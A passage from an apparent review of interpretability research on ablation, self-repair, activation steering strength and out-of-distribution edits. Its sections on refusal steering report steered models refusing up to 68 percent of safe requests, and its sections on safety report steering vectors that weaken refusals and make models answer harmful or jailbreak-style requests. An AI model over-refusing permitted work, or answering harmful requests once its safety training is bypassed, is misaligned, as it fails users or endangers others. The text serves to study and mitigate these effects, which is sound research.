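A newer study, Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), found much less sensitivity to the choice between zero and mean ablation. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, then ablated the circuits themselves and measured how far accuracy fell. Across pairs of tasks, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs. For circuits made of single MLP units, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the circuit.

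Their main conclusions also held under both zero and mean ablation. Under their main selection method, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs hurt that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did, by 0.7 percentage points with zero ablation and 1.6 with mean ablation. For circuits of single units, the difference was 29.4 and 36.1 points, respectively. The selection method mattered more than the ablation method. Two ways of estimating importance produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23 percent of their combined heads and MLPs.

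These results are compatible with Miller and colleagues' results. Li and Subramani selected each circuit once and kept it fixed, so they did not test whether they would have selected a different one with another ablation method. Their circuits of heads and MLPs also contained many whole MLPs, and removing those may ruin a model's performance whatever replaces them. A broad comparison between tasks can hold even if a change of method would move a single circuit's score from 80 to 110 percent.

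### The Hydra effect

Besides rescaling by LayerNorm, self-repair involves changes in what later components output.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate for an ablated one, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by resampling its output from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer before and after. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70 percent of the drop in that logit.

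Wang and colleagues saw similar backup behavior in GPT-2 Small and suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random units. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain the effect there. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a model would be protected against damage it never encounters in use.

They illustrate the two responses with a small model in which a component copies a number u from the input, so x = u, and the output is y = x + f:

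Erasure: f = −x

Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With erasure, the output is 0 whether or not a researcher sets x to 0. With self-repair, the output is u whether or not x is 0. Ablation would show no effect under either erasure or self-repair, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the component does nothing.

Optimal ablation does not correct for compensation by later layers. It minimizes the loss at the model's output, so any such compensation lowers the ablated component's importance score.

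### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the apparent repair after an ablation is a response that was already there before it. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two MLP units, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right verdict.

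Let a and a′ be a core unit's values on a statement and on its partner. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast Δ = a′ − a, replacing the unit's value with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit alone, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For the singular-plural unit at 6, with a partner at −4, the doses are:

| Replacement | Dose |
|---|---|
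| Original value, 6 | 1 |
| Mean, 1 | 0 |
| Zero | −0.2 |
| Resampled value, 6 or −4 | 1 or −1 |

Real units vary more. If one pair has values of 4 and 2 and the dataset's mean is still 1, replacing the 4 with the mean gives a dose of −2, which overshoots the partner's value of 2. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. A researcher who applies mean ablation to every prompt therefore gives each prompt a different dose without choosing it. In Li and Janson's terms, a dose of 0 comes closest to pure deletion, and a negative dose also spoofs the opposite answer.

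Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later unit r contributes to the right verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r measures how strongly the unit responds to the core, and own_r is the unit's contribution at the midpoint. A counterweight is a unit with a negative slope, and a relay is a unit with a positive one. Suppose a counterweight has own_r = 1 and γ_r = −3. In the unedited model it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the right verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1. Someone who compared only these two states would conclude that the unit began to compensate. According to the dose account, the unit's response to the core never changed, and its opposition weakened because the core's signal did.

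Of 81 later directions that the core could affect, most of them single units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. This is good evidence of a smooth response, though other smooth curves might have fit as well, since the new doses lay between the old ones. The response leveled off beyond −1. Slopes tended to be steeper for units that the model's weights linked more closely to the core, but the weights did not predict a slope's sign.

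### How the two accounts differ

The dose account agrees with the Hydra paper about erasure, f = −x, which is a counterweight. Erasure contributes −u in the unedited model, and this contribution rises steadily to 0 as x shrinks. They disagree about self-repair in the sense of the second formula, where something switches on because a signal is missing.

| Test | A backup that switches on | A standing response |
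|---|---|---|
| Move the core a quarter of the way to its partner's value | No response, or the full response | A quarter of the full response |
| Change the replacement value | Similar repair whenever the signal is missing | Repair that varies with the dose |
| Compare true and false statements after inserting the same constant in both | The backup may carry new information about which is true | The unit carries only what it already got from elsewhere |
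| Look for likely compensators before any ablation | Nothing in the unedited model need reveal them | The weights give a rough ranking |

McGrath and colleagues compared different prompts, each with a complete ablation, and found that compensation grew roughly in line with the effect they had removed. This result is consistent with both a standing response and the self-repair formula. In the formula, f switches from 0 to u, so it is larger on prompts where u is larger. Only partial doses on the same prompt can distinguish the two explanations.

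Ahmad and colleagues did use partial doses, and the standing response clearly fits better for most of the units they tested. But they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the 52 counterweights they found are weak evidence of how common counterweights are in general. All the main experiments used a single task and read the answer from a single token. On the sentences about Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small fit the law, all as counterweights, and the other three remain unexplained.

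A unit that does not respond to the core in the unedited model and becomes active only after an ablation would contradict the dose account. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out such units elsewhere. A unit like that would be a hidden pathway, and if it restored the right answer, a researcher could easily mistake it for a backup that is normally available in the model.

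## How outputs change as an edit grows stronger

The straight-line fits from Ahmad and colleagues apply only to single units and to edits no stronger than swapping in the value from a partner statement. Over a wider range of strengths, the effect on a model's output is usually nonlinear. A weak edit changes almost nothing, a stronger one produces the behavior the researcher wanted, and a very strong one makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense. The model's capabilities and safety behavior can change well before the text breaks down.

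### Small edits that change almost nothing

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured the response to small edits by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token. Calling these activations A and B, they ran the first prompt again with A replaced by

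A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. At each value they measured how far the last layer's output had moved from its unedited position.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". As the activation in Qwen2-0.5B was moved from the first prompt's to the second's, the output barely changed at first, changed sharply near the middle, and then barely changed again. An activation a fifth of the way along gave nearly the original output, although probably no text produces that activation. The researchers call the ranges where the output barely changes stable regions.

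The test was repeated on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps in output were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. In untrained models, the output changed almost linearly, so models learn these regions during training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

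Pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", also gave nearly straight lines. The researchers conclude that the two activations in such a pair probably lie in the same region. But they scaled every curve to end at 1, so a straight line shows that the change was even, without showing how large it was.

The choice of measure can also create a false plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) point out that KL divergence, a common measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, gives a step-shaped curve even for a steady change made just before the model computes its output. For this reason, they measured distances between vectors instead, as did Janiak and colleagues. On that measure, the stretch before the jump in GPT-2 Small slopes gently.

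### Activations built from SAE features

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether activations assembled from SAE features behave like real ones. They encoded a real activation from GPT-2 Small, replaced each active feature with another that is active about equally often, kept the original feature values, and decoded the result. In a more careful version, they also matched the angles between the features' directions.

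In one study's first experiment, researchers moved 1,000 real activations toward various targets in steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. Natural activations at this point in the model are typically about 56 long.

| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Features matched for frequency and angle | 43.5 |
| Features matched for frequency only | 49.6 |
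| Random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations | 52.5 |

The carefully built activations look almost real here, partly because they lay closer to the starting points than the frequency-matched ones did, so the same number of steps covered more of the distance to them. When each step was instead 1 percent of the distance to the target, even features picked at random matched the real targets slightly better than the carefully built ones did. The gap between the two distributions was 0.19 for random features and 0.22 for the carefully built activations, where 0 means identical.

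The second experiment moved each kind of activation toward a random vector and measured how far it could go before the output changed by a fixed amount. Real activations could move farther than the others. The carefully built ones could move about as far as random vectors could, and those matched only for frequency could move less far. SAE reconstruction error explained little of the difference.

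An activation can therefore consist entirely of features at ordinary values and still lack the plateau around a real activation, where small edits barely change the output. The evidence comes from one layer of one small model, and the activations tested had every feature replaced. Clamping a single feature leaves much more of the original activation intact, so it may preserve more of the plateau.

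### Error correction along feature directions

One explanation for plateaus is that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so each active feature also produces weak false signals of others. Later layers would have to suppress those signals while still responding to features that are present. If they do, moving an activation along one feature's direction should affect the output more easily than moving it along a mixture of two features' directions.

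Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. They rotated an activation at layer 2 toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, until the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles needed for two separate directions. For a mixture set by the angle φ, where 0° is all the first direction and 90° all the second, they fitted the required angle α with

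(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

If p is 2, a mixture of directions crosses the threshold as easily as the single directions do, allowing for their different sensitivities. A mixture needs a stronger edit to cross it when p is larger.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting sets of prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE features that were most active | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
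| Directions optimized to have large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random sets of prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main axes of variation in natural activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The first three kinds, which are the candidates for real features, all have averages above 2. The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models. The comparison with random sets of prompts is especially useful because the researchers built those directions in the same way but without a shared concept.

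The effect is small, however. For two equally sensitive directions, a p of 2.4 means that the sine of the angle must be about 6 percent larger for an even mixture than for either direction alone. If each direction had an independent threshold, the figure would be 41 percent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their candidate directions only approximate the model's true features, which would pull p toward 2. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell toward 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features.

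They also discuss other explanations, for example that natural activations may lie near a curved surface and later layers may pull small departures back toward it. p alone cannot identify features, because in preliminary experiments the directions with the highest p did not otherwise behave like features.

In either case, later layers would be correcting the activation while the edit is still in place. A weak edit with no effect is therefore poor evidence that a feature does nothing, because an edit strong enough to overcome the correction may have a large effect.

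### The range where steering works

Templeton and colleagues used stronger edits in their examples from Claude 3 Sonnet. They clamped features at every token to multiples of each feature's maximum activation on the dictionary's training data. At 3 times its maximum, the feature for errors in code made the model invent an error message for a correct program. At 5 times its maximum, a feature for addition made the model treat a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as one that adds them, and answer 3.

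In "Scaling Monosemanticity", getting interesting results usually required setting a feature to values outside its observed range. The strength needed varied by feature, and the experiments typically used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

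Templeton and colleagues suspect that large clamps are necessary because each clamp changes only one feature, while on natural text several related features would be active together. Suppose a later layer makes the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge when the features for the bridge, landmarks and San Francisco add up to 20. On natural text their values might be 8, 6 and 6. A researcher who clamps only the bridge feature would have to set it to 20, 2.5 times its natural value, to make up for the other two being inactive. One way to test this explanation would be to clamp all three features within their usual ranges.

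Another possible reason is that an edit has to be large enough to leave the stable region around the original activation. Under either explanation, keeping a single feature within its observed range could make steering safer but useless.

Some steering vectors seem to have no useful range of strengths. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked, built an ordinary steering vector for each from a handful of examples, and adjusted its strength by hand. Two of the vectors worked about as well as the features. For the other five, they found no strength that usefully steered the model. They expect that vectors built from more examples might do as well as features or better.

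### A theory of steering strength

Two theories from February 2026 are meant to explain the whole curve. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) begins with a simplified language model that has no attention, MLPs or normalization. The model stores a vector for each prompt and multiplies that vector by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. The theory assumes that the trained model exactly reproduces the probabilities in the data.

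Suppose a researcher steers this model toward a concept with a difference of averages. The new probability of a token z is then

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Z

Here p(z) is the original probability, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. M(z) measures how much more likely the token is after prompts with the concept than after prompts without it, using average logarithms of the probabilities. The table shows what happens to three tokens when someone steers toward joy:

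| Strength α | "ecstatic", M = 2 | "pleasant", M = 1 | "the", M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

As the edit grows stronger, the probability of "pleasant" rises and then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely, even though "pleasant" fits the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way, and that tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it. A moderate strength can therefore favor the concept while leaving the model a reasonable choice of words.

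They also derive how weak steering affects the prediction loss:

increase in loss ≈ ½Vα²

V is the variance of M(z) under the model's own probabilities, averaged over prompts. Training has already minimized the loss, so a small step in either direction raises it. The increase therefore has no term proportional to α, and doubling the strength of a weak edit quadruples the increase.

A rise in loss under weak steering does not show that the edit has caused an artifact. The simplified model has no later layers that an unusual vector could disrupt, yet its loss still rises, because a model steered toward joy predicts ordinary text less well. This would happen even if the edit produced perfectly natural activations.

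In real transformers, normalization makes everything except the steering vector negligible when an edit is very strong. As the strength grows without limit, the output provably stops depending on the prompt. If every token receives the same vector, the model then predicts the same next token at every position, which could explain the endless repetition in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predicted shapes on eleven models and twelve concepts. The probabilities of most of the top tokens at a strength of 200 rose and fell as predicted, and a few kept rising. The share of responses that a judge model rated as showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some exceptions, punctuation became the most likely output and the text degenerated. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around a strength of zero and leveled off at high strengths.

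The simplified model predicts the shapes better than it predicts which tokens will dominate the output. When the researchers edited middle layers, the dominant tokens were generally not those with the most extreme M. They recommend finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the setting that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss under a set limit.

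### A theory of declining validity

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to activations leaving their natural region. They used pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a concept and the other showing its opposite. They define preference as the log odds of the first answer over the second, and utility as the log odds that the model gives either answer rather than something else.

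They assume that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the natural region. For an edit of strength m, they describe this reliability, which they call validity, with

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−k)

D is 1 at m₀, where the edited activation is assumed to be natural, and falls toward 0 on either side. L sets how far the edit can go before D falls much, and k sets how steeply it then falls. All three can differ between positive and negative steering. The two curves are

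preference = (am + c)D(m) + b

utility = uD(m) + b′

The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Stronger steering increases preference through the term *am*, but also reduces D. With m₀ = 0, L = 4, k = 1, a = 1 and the other constants in the preference formula at zero, preference is 0.8 at a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and falls back to 0.8 at a strength of 4. With k = ½, preference instead levels off near 2 as strength increases.

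Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to steering vectors in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and from 0.97 to 0.99 for utility. Scaling changes to the model's weights up and down in the same way gave similar curves.

These fits support the theory less strongly than they appear to. With separate decay settings for each sign of m, the preference formula has nine free parameters and the utility formula has eight, enough to fit many smooth curves. The researchers also estimated D from the curves instead of using a measured distance from natural activations. A good fit shows that utility declines in this pattern, but not that leaving the natural region causes the decline.

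Their measure of utility can also fall while the text remains good. If steering makes a model write an enthusiastic restaurant review in different words, both prepared reviews become less likely, so the measured utility falls.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the decline around zero as a direct result of changing which tokens the model prefers, while Xu and colleagues attribute it to later layers handling the activation less well. Both effects could occur together, and the shape of the curve isn't enough to determine how much each contributes.

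Xu and colleagues also trained steering vectors to increase preference while keeping both answers likely. On a test that combines concept, instruction-following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, their vector for Gemma scored 1.65, compared with 1.06 for a simple difference of averages. The training rewarded likely answers directly, so it would probably have raised the score even if the theory were wrong.

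### Refusal steering and lost capability

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the performance lost when an edit succeeds. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini and found candidate features among those active while the model refused to explain how to make a weapon. They then clamped the candidates one at a time and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in every run, so discarding it did not cause the losses below.

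They compared the results with those from a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before answering. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Unedited | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
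| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

These clamps are raw feature values, so they can't be compared with the numbers for Claude 3 Sonnet, which are multiples of a maximum. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 added about 5 points to refusals of unsafe requests but lowered MMLU by 23 points and GSM8K by 34. A researcher who tested only one strength could easily miss how quickly the benchmark scores fall.

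O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals do not explain its lower scores. On MMLU, which offers four choices per question, the steered model picked C much more often than any other answer. This suggests that the edit disrupted how the model chooses an answer, and the score can't show how much of its knowledge remained.

The losses probably have little to do with refusal. The system prompt made the model refuse more, using activations that come from ordinary text, and left both benchmark scores almost unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt had a weaker effect on unsafe requests. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy also lowered benchmark scores, in some cases by more than amplifying the refusal feature did. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying refusal lowered MMLU from 68.0 to 59.1 percent.

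These comparisons suggest that the losses come from the method rather than the concept, but they do not establish that out-of-range values are the cause. A clamp active at every token can also interfere with a task by adding irrelevant information, even at a value the feature sometimes reaches. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as purely observational and do not determine the mechanism.

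### Steering that weakens safety training

Steering can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the vector is unrelated to them. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) studied vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. The researchers tested harmful requests in plain form and in forms designed to get around safety training, then tried to remove the part of each vector that weakened refusals.

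Their correction subtracts one direction r, of length 1, from the steering vector v:

v* = v − (r·v)r

They learned r by rewarding refusals of harmful requests, subject to two limits. The corrected vector had to keep the intended effect on behavior, and it could not make the model refuse more harmless requests. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer:

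| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Known refusal direction removed from v | Learned direction removed from v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept, on average, 105 percent of the intended effect in the smaller Qwen model, 88 percent in the larger one and 113 percent in Llama. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, by at most about 4 percentage points on a test of borderline cases.

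Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of the vector that reduces safety is largely separable from the part that steers behavior. The preserved steering effects support this, with some qualifications. The correction made both Qwen models safer than they had been without steering, so it did more than undo the damage. In one test on Llama, dropping the requirement to preserve the steering effect moved the behavior opposite to the intended direction, so removing just any direction that improves safety is not enough to separate the two parts.

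Steering by the same amount in the opposite direction helps show whether the safety loss is an artifact. If an edit did harm only through its size, opposite steering should do similar harm. In the Qwen models, opposite steering usually made unsafe answers less common, which fits a real overlap between the steering vector and directions involved in refusal. The safety loss would then be a side effect of that overlap. In Llama, steering in either direction often weakened safety, so disruption from unusual activations remains a plausible contributor.

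### Which effects come from out-of-range values?

The evidence that out-of-range values cause a given problem varies greatly, and it is strongest for the most extreme edits.

| Effect | Are out-of-range values the cause? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Suspected | GPT-2 Small responds later to moves toward random vectors than to moves toward real activations |
| Repetition or incoherence | Shown for the most extreme edits, suspected for moderate ones | A proof that the prompt stops mattering, and a loss that levels off at high strengths |
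| Lost capability | Suspected | Amplifying an unrelated feature also lowers scores, while a safety prompt barely does |
| Changed unrelated behavior | Suspected in some cases, with overlapping directions a better explanation in others | Opposite steering often has opposite effects on safety in Qwen, but not in Llama |

An edit can also appear to have no effect because the model corrects itself. A steered model might begin an off-topic answer, then abandon it and start again while the vector is still active. A judge who scores only the final answer would miss the edit's effect on the earlier text. Reading complete responses would distinguish this self-correction from an edit that later layers suppressed.

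The most informative missing experiment on lost capability would compare a single large clamp with several related features kept within their usual ranges, with both interventions producing the same refusal rate. If only the large clamp lowered benchmark scores, that would be strong evidence of an artifact. If both lowered them equally, the loss would more likely come from steering toward refusal at every token.

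## Measuring how far an edit strays and bringing it back

If out-of-range values cause a side effect, the side effect should shrink when the edit keeps activations closer to natural ones. Testing this requires a way to measure the distance from natural activations and a way to reduce it without losing the edit's intended effect. Researchers have proposed several of each, but no single measure detects every kind of unnatural activation.

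### What each measure misses

The simplest check compares an activation's length and direction before and after the edit. In one experiment in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering with three features at a strength of +500 made activations 1.56 times as long, with a cosine similarity of 0.68 to the originals. At −500 the figures were almost the same, 1.50 and 0.64. But the positive edit put words from the intended group into 89 percent of the completions, while the negative edit reduced the output to placeholder text.

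Such figures also need a baseline, because natural activations differ from one another too. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared its edits of Gemma 3's activations with natural variation across 3,000 trials. Edited activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, and the middle 90 percent of natural pairs had length ratios between 0.90 and 1.11, so the check on length is convincing. For direction, the paper reports only that every cosine exceeded 0.99. Since 95 percent of natural pairs had a cosine of at least 0.997, an edit at 0.992 would fit that report and still be unusual.

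The Mahalanobis distance takes into account that activations vary more in some directions than in others:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average natural activation, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much natural activations vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 1 along another, moving 5 units from the average is a shift of 0.5 standard deviations along the first and 5 along the second.

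Two other measures compare whole sets of activations. The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the edited activations to turn them into the natural set. The Fréchet distance uses only each set's average and covariance:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The symbol tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For single numbers, the formula is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

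Suppose natural activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 10, centered on the origin. The measures then rate four edits as follows:

| Edit | Average length, relative to natural | Average Mahalanobis distance | EMD | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Double every activation's length | 2 | 2.83 | 10 | 100 |
| Move every activation to the center | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
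| Replace the circle with a bell-shaped cloud of equal average and covariance | 0.89 | 1.25 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Turn every activation to the opposite side | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

The center is the most typical point by Mahalanobis distance, although no natural activation is near it. The Fréchet distance does not distinguish the circle from the cloud. None of the four measures detects the last edit, which replaces each input's activation with another input's.

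Grant and colleagues also describe local measures. One is the distance from the edited activation to a flat patch fitted through the nearest natural activations. In the example, this distance would correctly be 10 units for the center of the circle, but it would still be zero for the last edit.

Re-encoding the edited activation with an SAE is only a partial check. A jump in reconstruction error is a warning sign, but some unnatural vectors produce no error, and features also switch off after ordinary rewording.

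The most direct test for hidden pathways is to check whether the edit activates any ReLU units that are silent on natural text. This test can find a pathway even when the distances look harmless. In the small circuit from Grant and colleagues, the edit that activated the silent unit had a length of only 0.87, while the two natural class-A states are 1.41 apart. However, models with smooth activation functions need an arbitrary cut-off for counting a unit as off, and checking only MLP units misses changes in attention.

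### Three common methods leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues used the EMD to test three kinds of edit. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they added the average difference between two conditions to activations from 100 contexts, and they separately replaced 2,000 activations with an SAE's reconstructions. For learned subspace patching, they repeated a published experiment with Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions to copy.

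In each case they compared the edited activations with the natural ones the edit was meant to imitate. As a baseline, they also compared natural activations with other natural activations, since two finite samples never match exactly. All three methods produced larger distances than this baseline. The SAE result is perhaps the most awkward for researchers, because no feature had been changed.

These edits often changed behavior as intended, so an edit's success is poor evidence that the resulting activation is natural. An activation's distance from natural ones doesn't show that the edit did harm. To find out whether a departure matters, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation onto the local patch of natural ones and testing whether the part this removes affects later computation. They warn that the test is approximate and can fail when the effect depends on context.

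### Clipping and editing only where needed

The corrections that assume least need only a record of the values a direction or feature normally takes. Let p be how far an activation x points along a direction v of length 1, and let τ be a threshold. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines two limited edits:

cap: x → x − max(0, p − τ)v

floor: x → x + max(0, τ − p)v

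A floor of τ = 5 raises a projection of 2 to 5 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. Additive steering with a strength of 3 would raise the projection of 7 to 10.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied a floor of this kind to a direction associated with a chatbot's default persona. Its threshold was the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 samples, which was also about the average for ordinary Assistant responses. The edited projection therefore always has a common value, but the rest of the activation is unchanged, so the combination can still be unnatural. The edit had to act at several layers at once to have a useful effect.

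Clipping may remove the intended effect along with the artifact. A strict limit would have ruled out most of the clamps that Templeton and colleagues found useful.

Some methods limit where an edit applies. Setting a feature to zero already does this, since it changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trains a classifier to separate desired from undesired activations and edits only those on the wrong side, moving their projections to the desired group's average plus α standard deviations. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) computes a gate at the last token of the prompt and uses it to weaken the edit throughout the response.

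A conditional edit works only as well as its detector, and it doesn't make the edited activations any more natural. Suppose a clamp at −20 breaks the model wherever it applies, but the feature is active on only 1 percent of a benchmark's tokens. The benchmark score might barely change, even though the model still produces nonsense when writing about the feature's topic.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose a separate strength for each token. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behavior, reduce them to fewer dimensions, and find the Mahalanobis distance ε within which 95 percent of them lie. The strength is then the largest α that satisfies

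d(x + αv) ≤ ε

In one dimension, with an average of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and ε = 2, the limit is 14, so a token at 3 moves by 11 and a token at 9 moves by 5. In more dimensions, the line from x along v may miss the allowed region. The method then stops at the closest point on the line, which is still out of range.

The method had an average rank of 1.67 for steering performance across six models and seven datasets, where 1 is best. A competing adaptive method averaged 1.93, and the better of two fixed strengths averaged 2.52. Most of the gain seems to come from adapting the strength, with the distance limit adding a little more.

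### Weighting damage by covariance

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, change the route instead of the strength. They fix how closely the edited activation must align with the steering direction, then look for the least disruptive activation that meets this requirement:

minimize (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = α

Here h is the original activation scaled to length 1, x is the edited one, d is the steering direction and α is the required cosine similarity. Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, so it gives most weight to directions in which activations are usually large. The argument is that those directions carry features the model uses often, and that changing them disturbs the model more. After the search, the method restores the activation's original length.

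For example, suppose h = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d = (0, 0, 1), the required cosine is 0.6, and Σ weights the first coordinate by 9 and the second by 1. Rotating h directly toward d gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), and the damage in the first two coordinates is 9 × 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.155. The activation (0.6, 0.53, 0.6) has the same length and alignment, but its damage is 0.073 because it leaves the first coordinate unchanged. The algorithm starts from the direct rotation and adjusts it step by step to reduce the damage while keeping the alignment fixed. If Σ weights every direction equally, the direct rotation is already the best answer.

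An edit can do little damage by this measure and still produce an unnatural activation. The objective uses Σ and the Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹, so they rank directions in opposite order. Starting from an average of zero, moving 2 units along a direction with variance 100 does 400 units of damage and gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.2. The same move along a direction with variance 1 does 4 units of damage and gives a distance of 2. The objective protects what the model usually represents, partly by pushing changes into directions where natural activations hardly vary.

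In Qwen 2.5 14B, damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on each of six short benchmarks. This is limited evidence for the damage measure because the researchers varied the steering strength, and stronger edits would raise almost any measure of distance while lowering accuracy. The comparison with direct rotation isolates the effect of the weighting, and the gains are small. When models were steered into answering harmful requests, the success rate in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 52.7 to 54.8 percent and benchmark accuracy rose from 60.1 to 60.4 percent. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the success rate fell from 7.6 to 6.9 percent and accuracy was unchanged.

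### Steering along a curve

The activations for some concepts form a ring, which a covariance matrix cannot describe. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (May 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve was a loop with the days in order.

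They then steered from one day to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the loop. On a perfect circle of radius 10, the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 2.2 from the center, while every natural average would be 10 from it.

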